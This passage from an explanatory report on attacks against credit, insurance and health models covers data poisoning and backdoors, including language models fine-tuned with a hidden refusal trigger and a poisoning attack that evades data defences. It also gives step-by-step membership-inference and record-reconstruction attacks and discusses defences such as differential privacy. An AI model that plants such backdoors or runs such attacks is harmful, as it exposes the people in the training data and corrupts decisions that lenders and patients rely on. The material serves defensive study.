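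The part of the study most relevant to insurers and banks is on fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on old claims therefore can't rely on the number of claims for protection. But Souly and colleagues didn't try to change a risk assessment, which may take more poisoned examples than making a model produce gibberish. They also didn't test whether backdoors from the original training survive the later training that developers use to make a model safe, though further training on clean text slowly weakened these backdoors.

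*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* applies the argument to hospitals. It estimates that an attack needs 100 to 500 poisoned samples, whatever the size of the dataset. However, its example of 250 poisoned images causing a hospital network to miss lung cancers is hypothetical. A fixed number also can't apply to every attack, since the ring's 60 loans would not open a bracket of 1,000.

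### Which defences would stop the ring

Outlier removal deletes training records that look unusual. It would catch the crude trigger on network traffic but miss the ring's loans, which look like any other repaid starter loans. It often fails against careful forgeries too. Tajalli and colleagues' backdoor got past common outlier detectors, and in over 78% of cases past Spectral Signatures, a method that looks for poisoned records by the traces they leave inside a trained model. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested Huber regression, which limits the pull of records far from the model's predictions, and found that it protected poorly on three of four datasets, including Lending Club interest rates and heart disease. For language models, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built a poisoning attack that survived 11 defences applied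 to the data, including paraphrasing every example with another model. They recommend auditing the model after training as well.

Alparslan's exact copies are easier to find. Checking the table for duplicates of each new application caught all of them and wrongly flagged about 2% of ordinary records. This check would miss a copy with one value slightly changed.

Provenance records show where each training record came from and who has changed it. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) proposes tying fraud labels cryptographically to the evidence behind them, so that nobody can change a label without detection. This works well against label flipping, but it would still certify the ring's loans, which are authentic. Provenance records help against the ring only if they also include the device, bank account and broker behind each loan, which may show that 60 borrowers are one group.

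Delaying retraining gives auditors time to find a flipped label, but it doesn't stop the ring, which has already repaid its loans and can wait. Random sampling doesn't help either, because a lender that trains on half its records would still expect 15 defaults among 80 loans in the bracket, or 18.75%. Sampling works better against a single forged record if the lender trains ten models on separate tenths of the data and takes a vote, since the record then reaches only one model, but the ring's loans would reach all ten.

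Limits on influence are more promising. If no single source may supply more than a tenth of a bracket's records, only 11 of the ring's loans count and the rate stays at 27%. But the lender has to recognise that the loans share a source, and a ring with 60 stolen identities and separate bank accounts may look like 60 people. Weighting loans by size doesn't require the lender to identify the source. Defaulted loans then make up $150,000 of the $512,000 lent in the bracket, or 29.3%, and the ring would have to borrow and repay far larger sums to bring the rate below 20%.

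A protected test set is a set of records that the lender sets aside before an attack and never uses for training. It is worth having, but an overall score on it will miss most of these attacks. A backdoor has no effect without its trigger, and Alparslan's forged rows changed average performance on other records by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the ring's case, a test set of 1,000 old loans would contain about ten from the bracket. The poisoned model would predict roughly two defaults among them, compared with three expected at the true rate, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

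The lender would do better to compare the old and new models' decisions before switching. It would find that one bracket had moved from refusal to approval, and would see from the provenance records that all the new evidence came from $200 loans. An analyst might still judge the change genuine, but would have a reason to hold back the $5,000 loans until some loans larger than $200 had been repaid.

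If the lender finds out later, it needs a rollback. Restoring the previous model is quick but discards everything the lender has legitimately learned since. If the lender has a list of the records used to train each version, it can remove the 60 loans and retrain, which returns the bracket to 30%. For a foundation model that reads a live table, Alparslan recommends logging the rows used for each prediction, because an attacker can delete a forged row as soon as it has influenced a prediction. Rollback changes only future decisions, so the lender still has to collect on the loans it has already made.

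## What a model's answers reveal about the people in its data

Suppose a debt collector trains a model on its own overdue accounts to predict which borrowers will pay, then sells access to other lenders. Being in the training data is itself sensitive, as with the debt-relief programme in the first section. If a lender uses membership inference to show that an applicant's record was in the data, it learns that the applicant was once in collections, even if no credit file mentions it. The same attack on a hospital model trained only on patients with one type of cancer would reveal a diagnosis. Being in the training data of a bank's general credit model reveals much less, only that someone once borrowed there.

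*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) compares membership disclosure (learning that someone's record is in the data) with two older kinds of disclosure: linking an anonymous record to a person, and learning a confidential fact about someone. Membership alone is weaker than either, but it reveals a confidential fact whenever everyone in the data shares that fact. For example, if a dataset covers only patients with a certain disease, learning that someone is in it reveals that they have the disease, even if the table has no column for it.

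The attacker must already have most of the person's record, usually including the outcome that the model predicts, so a name alone isn't enough. An insurer with a completed application form might be able to carry out the attack, and so might someone who has bought stolen records.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. The simplest attack therefore treats any record with a confident, correct prediction as part of the training data. This works badly because some records are easy to predict. Almost any credit model will correctly predict that a borrower with little debt and twenty years in the same job will repay, whether or not that borrower's record was in its training data.

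In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried the simple attack on an image classifier. The attack was right 60% of the time when half the images were members of the training set. But of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were.

Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, compares the model's confidence in a record with what it would be if the record had or hadn't been in the data. It has four steps:

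1. The attacker collects similar data and trains many comparison models, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Each comparison model gives a probability *p* for the record's true outcome. The attacker converts it to log-odds, because these values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the "in" models and another to the "out" models.
4. The attacker queries the real model and compares the heights of the two curves at the value it returns.

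Suppose that for one applicant the "in" models average 2.0 and the "out" models 1.0, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 73%. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.5. The real model returns 1.8, or about 86%. The likelihood ratio is

exp(−(1.8 − 2.0)² / (2 × 0.5²)) / exp(−(1.8 − 1.0)² / (2 × 0.5²)) = e^(−0.08) / e^(−1.28) = e^1.2 ≈ 3.3

so this answer is 3.3 times as likely if the applicant was in the data.

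The applicant may still be unlikely to be in the debt collector's data. If 1% of people like this applicant are in it, the odds before the attack are 1 to 99. The model's answer multiplies those odds by 3.3, giving 3.3 to 99, or a probability of about 3.2%. A lender that rejected such applicants on this evidence would be wrong about 97 times in 100. If half of such people were in the data, the same answer would raise the probability to 77%. Many experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes attacks look more useful than they would be against a small group in a large population.

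The attacker needs a ratio of 99 to get from a 1% starting point to even odds, which in this example requires an answer of about 2.65. A member's record would produce an answer that high about one time in ten, and a non-member's about one time in 2,000.

### Why averages hide the most exposed people

Some records are much easier to detect, such as that of a surgeon who defaulted in data where every other surgeon repaid. Comparison models trained without this record predict repayment and give the true outcome log-odds of −1.0 on average. Those trained with it average 2.0. If the real model again returns 1.8, which did not expose the previous person, the ratio is e^15.6, or about 6 million. The fitted curve is unreliable that far into its tail, but even a much smaller ratio would be enough to conclude that the surgeon's record was in the training data.

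An attack's average accuracy can hide how much it reveals about a few people. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. The first identifies 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random for the rest, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. On a dataset of 100,000 people, the first exposes 100 of them with certainty, and the second is practically useless.

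Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the share of members an attack finds (the true-positive rate) while holding the share of non-members it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate) at 0.1% or less. By this measure, LiRA found ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

Tree models have held up fairly well in this kind of test. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, ran LiRA against decision trees, random forests and XGBoost on six datasets, most of them medical. They tried about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. At the two lowest false-positive rates they examined, the attack beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin in only 451 and 97 combinations, respectively.

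This is less reassuring than it looks because several of the datasets have fewer than 2,000 patients. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then allows at most one mistake, and with so few cases it is hard to distinguish the attack's accuracy from chance. When Preen and Smith compared the records that the attack ranked most and least likely to be members, the difference was almost always significant. The tree models leaked information about membership, but rarely enough of it to identify a particular patient with confidence.

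Domingo-Ferrer argues that people can usually deny being in the data, because someone who knows a neighbour's age, job and postcode may find a matching record that belongs to somebody else. The attacker can rule this out only if the data cover a whole population, and Domingo-Ferrer says membership is then trivial because everyone is a member. That is true of a national census but not of the debt collector. Its data may well cover all of its customers, but the attacker wants to know whether the neighbour is one of them. Deniability may not help much in practice, since an insurer can raise someone's price on suspicion alone.

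### Inferring a missing fact

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and tries to fill in the rest. The attacker can do this by running a membership test on the record with each possible value, such as "diagnosis: diabetes" and then "diagnosis: cancer", and picking the version that seems most likely to have been in the training data. This method has the same weaknesses as membership inference, and a feature with many possible values requires many tests.

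In a well-known early case, *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose depends partly on a patient's genes. With the model and some background information about a patient, they could infer the patient's genetic markers better than by guessing. The attack did not depend on membership in the training data. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) cites the study among earlier attacks.

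The standard objection is that this attack would work about as well on people who were never in the study. If carriers of a gene variant need a lower dose, anyone who knows that and a patient's dose can make a good guess about whether the patient has the variant. The attacker has used the model to learn a medical fact that holds for the whole population. Removing one patient's record from the training data would hardly change the guess, and the attacker can't tell from the guess whether the patient was in the data.

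A researcher can separate the two effects by also running the attack on people outside the training data. If the attack guesses the variant correctly for 80% of patients in the data and 78% of other patients, only the two extra points come from having been in the data. This distinction matters for choosing a defence, though it may not matter to a patient whose genes an insurer has guessed. Protecting the training records can remove the two points, but removing the other 78 would require the model to stop using the medical relationship that makes it useful.

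### Rebuilding training records from trees

An attacker can go further and try to reconstruct whole records. Random forests are vulnerable to this because common software saves how many training records with each outcome passed through each branch of every tree.

For example, in a forest trained on four loans, one tree's counts show that two borrowers repaid and that neither owned a home or had a car loan. Another tree's counts show that one of the two was under 30 and the other was older. Combining these counts gives the attacker both borrowers' complete rows. In a larger forest, the counts show how many borrowers meet a condition but not which ones, so the attacker uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for a table consistent with all the counts.

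Ferry and colleagues tried to reconstruct the training data of random forests, using criminal records from Florida, US census data and Taiwanese credit-card data. They trained each forest on 100 people, described by 15 to 22 yes-or-no features. When every tree used all 100 records and could grow to any depth, they recovered the whole dataset without error from forests of 100 trees. Their solver took less than four minutes on average.

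Forests normally use bagging, the random draw of records for each tree described in the previous section, so the attacker doesn't know how often each record counted in each tree. The attack still recovered most of the data, but some errors remained no matter how many trees the forest had. In four out of five runs with 100 trees of unlimited depth on the credit-card data, the solver found no consistent table within its five-hour limit. The general problem is computationally hard, and a bank may train its model on a million loans, so Ferry and colleagues have shown a serious weakness in small datasets more than a present danger to large ones.

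The attacker also needs the model file, because scores alone don't show the counts. The attacker could therefore be a vendor, an auditor or a thief. Before sharing a forest, a lender can delete the counts and keep only the answer at the end of each branch. The published attack needs the counts, although a variant might work without them.

A lender can also add random noise to the counts. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to forests whose noise meets a formal privacy limit, a kind of limit explained in the next section. On the credit-card data, random guessing got 26% of the features wrong. Using ten trees with five levels each, the attack got 18% wrong at a moderate noise setting and 24% at a stricter one. The only forests that fully resisted the attack predicted no better than a model that gives everyone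 the same answer.

This result may overstate the harm, for the same reason as the warfarin study. The random baseline ignores how common each value is. If 90% of people in the data have no previous default, an attacker who learns that from the forest and writes "no" in every row will beat the baseline without learning anything about a particular person. A fairer baseline would account for how common each value is. The perfect reconstructions from unprotected forests don't have this problem, because an attacker couldn't get 100 complete rows right from averages alone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, discusses reconstruction as a way to audit a model's privacy.

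Boosted trees can leak records during training. In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together and exchange trees or summary statistics instead of patient records. *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) showed that a hospital that follows the rules can still use what it receives to reconstruct another hospital's data.

The attack starts with the other hospital's first tree. Before training, the model gives every patient the same chance of a stroke, say 0.5. XGBoost stores a total called the Hessian for each branch. Each patient adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 to it, so a branch with a total of 3 holds 12 patients. The attacker can also work out the sum of the branch's prediction errors. Each patient without a stroke adds 0.5 to this sum and each patient with one subtracts 0.5, so if the sum is 4, ten of the patients had no stroke and two did. The questions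 along the branch give a range for each patient's age or blood sugar, and later trees narrow the ranges.

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested the attack on a public stroke dataset. In every system they tested, it recovered at least 73% of the data across all features, and up to 96% when they counted only the most important ones. Hospitals that choose federated learning to keep patient records on site should therefore check what information the shared trees contain.

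### Models that hold records when they predict

Tabular foundation models read labelled records from a table instead of retraining, so LiRA takes little compute to run against them. The attacker runs the same model on different tables, some with the target's record and some without, and doesn't have to train comparison models.

*TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) tested the foundation model TabPFN in this way, using 128 comparison tables. The tests varied whether the attacker sees probabilities or only decisions, and whether the attacker can add records to the private table. The results below are averages over five datasets. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.50.

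| Attacker sees | Attacker can add records | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | No | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| Probabilities | No | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| Decisions only | Yes | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| Probabilities | Yes | 0.96 | 75.4% |

An attacker who sees only the model's decisions and can't add training records makes small random changes to the target's record and counts how often the decision stays the same. Decisions tend to be slightly more stable for people whose records are in the training data. An attacker who can add records inserts copies of the target's record with the wrong outcome until the decision flips. This takes more copies if the true record is already in the data, because it counteracts the false ones. An attacker who can add records and also sees the model's probabilities adds up to 20 false copies and then runs the likelihood ratio attack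 (LiRA).

The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. An appendix to the same paper gives the average for probabilities alone as 17.3% instead of 9.9%, and most of that comes from a dataset of vehicle shapes, where the attack found 64% of members. On German credit records, the attack found 4.7% of members, but adding 20 false copies raised that to 99.8%.

Even with this near-perfect detection rate, an attacker can't be sure that a flagged person is in the data when members are rare. If 1% of the people tested are in the table, a 1% false-positive rate produces about as many false alarms as there are members, so only about half the people flagged would be in the table. If the attacker had only the probabilities, about one in 22 would be.

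The attack also works on larger tables. Using probabilities alone, it found 8.6% of members in a dataset of about 45,000 bank customers and 3.8% in one of about 49,000 people from the US census.

Wahdany and colleagues also propose a defence called TabPATE. It splits the private records among several copies of the model, which vote on the outcomes of invented records. It adds noise to the votes, then makes later predictions using only the invented records and their voted outcomes. On German credit data, this reduced LiRA to nearly random guessing. But balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on good and bad loans, fell from 67.2% to 56.5% at the weaker privacy setting and 54.3% at the stronger one. The defence therefore removed most of the model's advantage over a coin flip, which scores 50%. It did not reduce accuracy on a diabetes dataset, so an organisation would have to test it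 on its own records.

### Language models fine-tuned on tables

An organisation can also write its tables out as text and fine-tune a language model on them. In *Tab-MIA*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) did this with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tried to tell which tables the models had been trained on. Their strongest attack uses the pieces of text in a table to which the model assigns the lowest probability, such as an odd number in an income column. If even these have a relatively high probability, the model was probably trained on the table.

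The risk grew with each training pass over the data. On US census records, the attack's AUC against Mistral 7B was 0.55 after one pass, 0.59 after two and 0.72 after three. On one set of Wikipedia tables, the AUC reached 0.98 after three passes. An organisation that stops after one pass gets much of the protection without other measures, provided the model has learned enough by then.

The text format also mattered. With California housing data, the attack scored 0.93 against Mistral when the text listed each column name beside its value, but only 0.55 when the text used JSON, a format with many brackets and quotation marks. Choosing such formats to reduce the risk, as German and colleagues suggest, is probably a weak defence. In a separate test, attacks often worked even when the attacker's format differed from the training format, and the safest and riskiest training formats differed by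 only about five points on average.

German and colleagues tested whole tables, or blocks of 20 rows when the table was long, so these scores don't measure the risk to one person. Someone who wants to know whether a single borrower was in the data has only one row, which gives the attack far less text to work with. German and colleagues also report AUCs of up to 0.72 for models they had not fine-tuned, on Wikipedia tables that these models had probably seen. But the comparison tables came from another AI model, so the attack may partly have detected AI-generated text.

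### Synthetic data

Some organisations avoid sharing real records by training a generator on them and releasing the synthetic records it produces. The synthetic records have similar averages and similar relationships between variables, but none is supposed to belong to a real person. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that releases synthetic records based on its cancer patients, and an insurer that uses them to check whether a new applicant was one of those patients.

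The insurer doesn't need access to the generator. One attack measures the distance from the applicant's record to the nearest synthetic record, since a generator that has memorised a patient's record may produce near-copies of it. Another compares the synthetic records with an equally large sample of real records from the general population. If 14 of the 20 records nearest to the applicant's are synthetic and 6 are from the population sample, the ratio is 2.3. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the generator was trained on the applicant's record or a very similar one.

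Ward and colleagues ran eight attacks of this kind on data from nine generators and 57 datasets. The most successful one had the highest AUC in only 16.2% of runs. A company that tests its synthetic data with one attack and finds no leak has little evidence that the data is safe, because another attack might have worked. Combining several attacks gave more consistent results, though no combination was always best.

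*MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer attack that trains a model on the synthetic data to predict each column from the others, then applies it to the target's real record. If the generator memorised that record, the predictions should be unusually accurate. The attack reached an AUC of up to 0.60 and identified 22% of members of the training data at a 10% false-positive rate. It came second in one track of a 2025 competition, where it identified 20%.

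That is modest, because if 1% of the people tested are members, each person the attack flags has about a 2.2% chance of being in the data. German and colleagues also assume that the attacker has similar real data and knows which type of generator the organisation used. Still, synthetic records can be riskier than a scoring interface in one way. A company can limit queries to an interface or switch it off, but anyone with a copy of a released table can keep trying new attacks on it for years. Ward and colleagues advise publishers to reveal as little as possible about the generator, which helps against attacks like MIA-EPT but not against those that need only the table.

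### Hiding confidence and reducing overfitting

A simple defence against LiRA is to return only the model's decision, because the attack relies on a precise measure of confidence. LiRA also relies on the model treating training records differently from new ones, so another simple defence is to reduce overfitting, which happens when a model learns details of its training records that don't help it predict new ones.

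Returning only decisions, without probabilities, works well against attackers who can only query the model. In the TabPATE tests, it cut the share of members found from 9.9% to 1.4%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. It also makes a model harder to copy, which gives lenders another reason to do it. But attackers who saw only decisions and could add records found 29.7% of members, three times as many as those who saw probabilities but couldn't add records. For a tabular foundation model, controlling who can add records to the table therefore matters more than hiding probabilities. The duplicate check from the previous section should also catch the false copies this attack relies on.

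The evidence on overfitting is more encouraging than early research suggested. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) retested LiRA with 256 comparison models against networks trained with ordinary methods for reducing overfitting, such as dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each training step. On a dataset of shopping records, these methods cut the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 4.5% to 0.8% and lowered the model's accuracy from 94.9% to 93.2%.

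On one set of images, the share fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, and to 0.5% when training started from a model already trained on other images. Accuracy rose in both cases. It fell slightly on the shopping records, so better privacy doesn't always come with better predictions, although Jebreel and colleagues emphasise the cases where it does.

The attacker also had to choose a threshold without seeing the real model's training data, as an outsider would. On the same images, with the ordinary methods alone, about 91% of the records that LiRA flagged were really members when members made up 10% of the people tested. When members made up 1%, the figure was about 67%, though it varied widely from model to model. An attacker who is right two times in three about a cancer diagnosis can still do harm, so these methods are more reliable for reducing the number of people exposed than for protecting each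 person.

An organisation also cannot easily find the exposed people and delete their records. When Jebreel and colleagues repeated the training with different random choices, LiRA flagged quite different records at its strictest settings, so someone who looks safe in one audit may be exposed when the organisation retrains.

A quick check is to divide the model's average error on new records by its average error on training records. For the unprotected image model this ratio was 71, although its accuracy was only six points lower on new images than on training images. A high ratio is a clear warning, but a model with a low ratio can still expose its members. LiRA found 4.5% of the unprotected shopping model's members, although that model's ratio was just 1.7.

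Tree models have simpler controls. Preen and Smith found that the riskiest ones had deep trees, many trees and few records at the end of each branch, or did not use bagging. If a branch ends with a single borrower, its answer depends on that borrower alone. Simple rules learned from one hospital dataset identified the riskiest fifth of settings on the other datasets with 91% to 95% accuracy, before anyone trained a model. Always answering "not risky" would be 80% accurate, so the rules improve on that by 11 to 15 percentage points.

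Avoiding the risky settings reduced model performance very little. For random forests on one medical dataset, it lowered the attack's AUC by 0.13 and the model's AUC by 0.005. Preen and Smith warn that passing such checks doesn't guarantee a model is safe, since some models that passed still leaked information.

The debt collector could also add ordinary borrowers to the training data, so that being in it no longer shows that someone was in collections. This protects everyone in the data from the basic attack. Domingo-Ferrer recommends a related step, training on a random sample of records so that nobody can be sure a given person was included. Sampling protects the people left out, but anyone still in a sample of overdue accounts was in collections. Even with ordinary borrowers mixed in, if the table has a column for collections, an attacker can test the applicant's record once with "yes"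 in that column and once with "no", and see which version looks more like a training record.

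## Differential privacy and computing on protected data

Returning only decisions and reducing overfitting make membership inference harder, but neither limits what a better attack might find. Differential privacy does, by limiting how much one person's record can affect the results. This limit holds regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power.

### Two datasets that differ in one person

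Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except for one person's record. A lender runs the same procedure on each, such as publishing a count or training a model, and the procedure includes some randomness. It is differentially private if every possible set of results satisfies

Pr[result from *D*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[result from *D*′]

and the same holds with the datasets swapped. The parameter *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the limit, and smaller values are stricter. At *ε* = 1, one person's record can't make any result more than 2.72 times as likely. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour is in the data, which is odds of 1 to 99. The result can raise those odds to 2.72 to 99 at most, a probability of about 2.7%. At *ε* = 5 the factor is 148, and the same suspicion could rise to 60%.

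The randomness usually comes from added noise. Suppose a lender publishes the number of defaults in a bracket, which is 30 if a certain borrower defaulted and 29 if not. The lender adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve whose height here falls by a factor of 2.72 for each unit of distance from the peak. If the published figure is 31.2, it lies 1.2 from 30 and 2.2 from 29, so that figure is 2.72 times as likely if the borrower defaulted as if not. The noise shifts the count by one on average, which hardly matters in a large bracket.

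Differential privacy's guarantee covers only what an attacker learns because a person's record was in the data. It wouldn't stop the attacker in the previous section from using a medical fact that holds for everyone to guess a gene variant.

### Clipping, noise and a budget

Training a model privately takes more than adding noise once, because the software reads the same records thousands of times. The standard method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary gradient training as follows:

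1. The software draws a random batch of borrowers and computes a separate gradient for each one.
2. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a preset limit to that limit.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds noise in proportion to the limit, and uses the result to adjust the weights.
4. An accounting program tracks the total privacy loss, so that the developer can choose enough noise to keep the whole run within a budget.

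In the toy model, one borrower's gradient is (*p* − outcome) × (1, *d*, *y*), where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. If the applicant scored at 31% had received a loan and defaulted, the gradient would be −0.69 × (1, 0.4, 2), which has a length of 1.57. A borrower with a debt ratio of 0.10 and thirty years in the job has a score near zero, so a default by that borrower gives a gradient about 30 long. Without clipping, this surprising default would move the model's weights 19 times as far as the other. A clipping limit of 1 shortens both gradients to a length of 1, so both defaults move the weights equally far.

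The noise is the same size whether the batch is large or small. If its standard deviation is 5, averaging reduces that to 0.005 in a batch of 1,000 borrowers and 0.1 in a batch of 50. Private training therefore reduces accuracy less on large datasets.

Recent work often measures privacy loss with Gaussian differential privacy, which limits the loss with a parameter *μ* (mu). Telling the two datasets apart must be at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on *μ*, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the previous section's first example of the likelihood-ratio attack, the "in" and "out" curves were two standard deviations apart. At *μ* = 0.4, no attack can do better than if they were 0.4 standard deviations apart. If membership is a coin toss, an attacker is right at most about 58% of the time. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members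 finds at most 2.7% of members.

Budgets are also easy to combine, because their squares add. Two releases with *μ* of 0.3 and 0.4 have a total *μ* of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

### PrivTab

DP-SGD is slow, and a developer has to repeat it for every dataset and privacy level. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced an alternative called PrivTab, a tabular foundation model pretrained on millions of simulated tables. The researchers added the privacy noise during pretraining, so the model learned to allow for it in its predictions.

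PrivTab reads a lender's table in a single pass and compresses it into a summary of fixed size. Every row adds a vector of limited length to each of the summary's 128 slots. Replacing one borrower can therefore change the totals by at most a fixed amount, however many rows the table has, and PrivTab adds enough Gaussian noise to mask a change of that size. It does this in three successive layers, then makes every prediction from the noisy summary.

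Computing on a private summary can't weaken the privacy guarantee unless the computation uses the original records again. The lender can keep the table offline and still answer any number of queries or share the summary, which it can't do with an ordinary tabular foundation model. TabPATE, from Wahdany and colleagues, also allows this, but it uses synthetic records instead of a summary.

Alrawajfeh and colleagues tested PrivTab on 33 public datasets at six privacy levels, against a privately trained logistic regression and a privately trained neural network. The table shows how far each model's average AUC fell below that of a non-private logistic regression. The second column gives the highest accuracy each privacy level allows an attacker who guesses whether a record was in the training data, when both answers are equally likely.

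| *μ* | Attacker's best accuracy | PrivTab | Private logistic regression | Private neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | −0.122 | −0.125 | −0.192 |
| 0.1 | 52% | −0.077 | −0.093 | −0.148 |
| 0.2 | 54% | −0.047 | −0.066 | −0.095 |
| 0.4 | 58% | −0.026 | −0.047 | −0.051 |
| 0.8 | 66% | −0.015 | −0.034 | −0.017 |
| 1.6 | 79% | −0.009 | −0.024 | +0.001 |

PrivTab's advantage is clearest at intermediate values of *μ*. At *μ* = 0.05, the private logistic regression does about as well, and both lose a lot of performance. The neural network catches up as the privacy limit loosens. At *μ* = 0.8, its average AUC almost matches PrivTab's, and it is already ahead in a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. At *μ* = 1.6, it is ahead on both measures.

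A logistic regression is a modest yardstick, however, as the AUCs on four of the financial datasets show.

| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression, no privacy | PrivTab, *μ* = 0.05 | PrivTab, *μ* = 0.4 | Private neural network, *μ* = 0.4 | Private neural network, *μ* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.720 | 0.584 | 0.707 | 0.600 | 0.712 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 5,910 | 0.881 | 0.673 | 0.793 | 0.758 | 0.799 |
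| Home-equity credit | 10,459 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| Credit-card defaults | 30,000 | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.748 | 0.766 |

On the two largest datasets, PrivTab beat the unprotected logistic regression even at the strictest setting, presumably because it can learn nonlinear relationships. A lender that already uses boosted trees would probably lose more performance than the averages show. On the Polish data, PrivTab lost 0.088 at *μ* = 0.4, more than three times the average loss.

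Lenders also need accurate probabilities, since they apply a cutoff to them. Log loss measures that accuracy and heavily penalises confident mistakes. At *μ* = 0.4, it was on average 28% higher for PrivTab than for the unprotected logistic regression, 38% higher for the private neural network and 151% higher for the private logistic regression. A few datasets unrelated to credit account for much of PrivTab's 28%. On credit-card defaults, its log loss was slightly lower than the unprotected model's.

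PrivTab fits a dataset in about 10 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the other two private models take minutes. Excluding its one-off pretraining, fitting PrivTab for the whole benchmark took 30 seconds of processor time, compared with about 130 hours for the neural network and 400 for the logistic regression. The other two were slow partly because Alrawajfeh and colleagues had to try several learning rates (the size of each training step) for them. Each trial reads the private data and so uses some of the privacy budget. With a total *μ* of 0.4, the trials used 0.2, leaving about 0.35 for the final model.

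They also ran the likelihood-ratio attack on 1,014 maternal health records, using 4,000 random halves of the data. Against two foundation models without privacy protection, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, the attack was close to 100% accurate on the most exposed records, but its AUC for the average record was only about 0.7 against either model. Against PrivTab at *μ* = 0.4, the attack's AUC averaged 0.51 and was no higher than about 0.53 for 95% of records. The privacy guarantee capped the AUC at 0.61, so this attack fell well short of the worst case. PrivTab's predictive AUC on these records was 0.787, compared with 0.793 for the unprotected logistic regression.

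### What can weaken the guarantee

A privacy proof applies to a procedure as specified, and a program can depart from that specification in ways that are hard to notice. For example, software often rescales each column before training. If it divides every income by the largest in the table, one very rich borrower changes everyone else's values, and clipping after this step does not limit that person's influence.

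PrivTab's main benchmark had this gap because Alrawajfeh and colleagues rescaled the columns with their true averages and spreads, to compare only the models. They closed it in a separate test on five datasets, using a privacy budget of 0.24 for noisy averages and spreads and 0.32 for predictions, which combine to 0.4. They got each column's range from a language model given only public descriptions of the data. On four of the five datasets, this worked about as well as using the true ranges.

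The researchers also checked the central steps of their proof with the proof checker Lean, though they state that Lean did not verify the program itself. They then attacked the running program to look for leaks. Such attacks can only disprove that a program is private, which they do if they succeed beyond the limit.

PrivTab's guarantee also assumes one row per person, which is easy to overlook. A borrower with three loans has three rows, so the combined limit is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which lets an attacker be right 73% of the time. In payment data, where one customer may have hundreds of rows, protecting single rows gives the customer almost no privacy.

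The mathematics also doesn't determine the correct privacy budget. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the usual way of stating that risk can mislead them. Many methods satisfy the definition of differential privacy only with a small extra allowance, *δ* (delta), so developers report two numbers, *ε* and *δ*. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) describe an example of private training in which an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of non-members can find at most 61% of members. Based on *ε* and *δ* alone, the limit would appear to be 99.95%. They also show that a system with *ε* = 8 can be more private than one with *ε* = 6 if the two use different values of *δ*. They recommend reporting *μ* instead, which describes the privacy of DP-SGD almost exactly.

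The budget also has to cover every release. A lender that retrains each month on the same borrowers at *μ* = 0.4 reaches a total *μ* of 0.4 × √12 ≈ 1.39 after a year, which raises the attacker's best accuracy from 58% to 76%. To keep the year's total at 0.4, each monthly model could use only about 0.12. PrivTab's average loss at *μ* = 0.1 was three times its loss at 0.4, so frequent retraining under a fixed budget substantially increases the loss.

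Small groups are likely to lose the most accuracy. The noisy count of defaults is off by one on average, which changes the default rate by 0.01 percentage points in a group of 10,000 borrowers. In a group of 20 with three defaults, one extra default raises the rate from 15% to 20%, and two would take it above the toy lender's cutoff. Clipping makes this worse because it shrinks the gradients of people the model predicts badly, and a model often predicts worst for groups with little training data. Loosening the privacy budget for a small group would improve accuracy for that group but expose the people who are easiest to single out. A lender should therefore measure accuracy separately for each group before it adopts a private model, and collect more data on small groups where it can.

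### Banks that train a fraud model together

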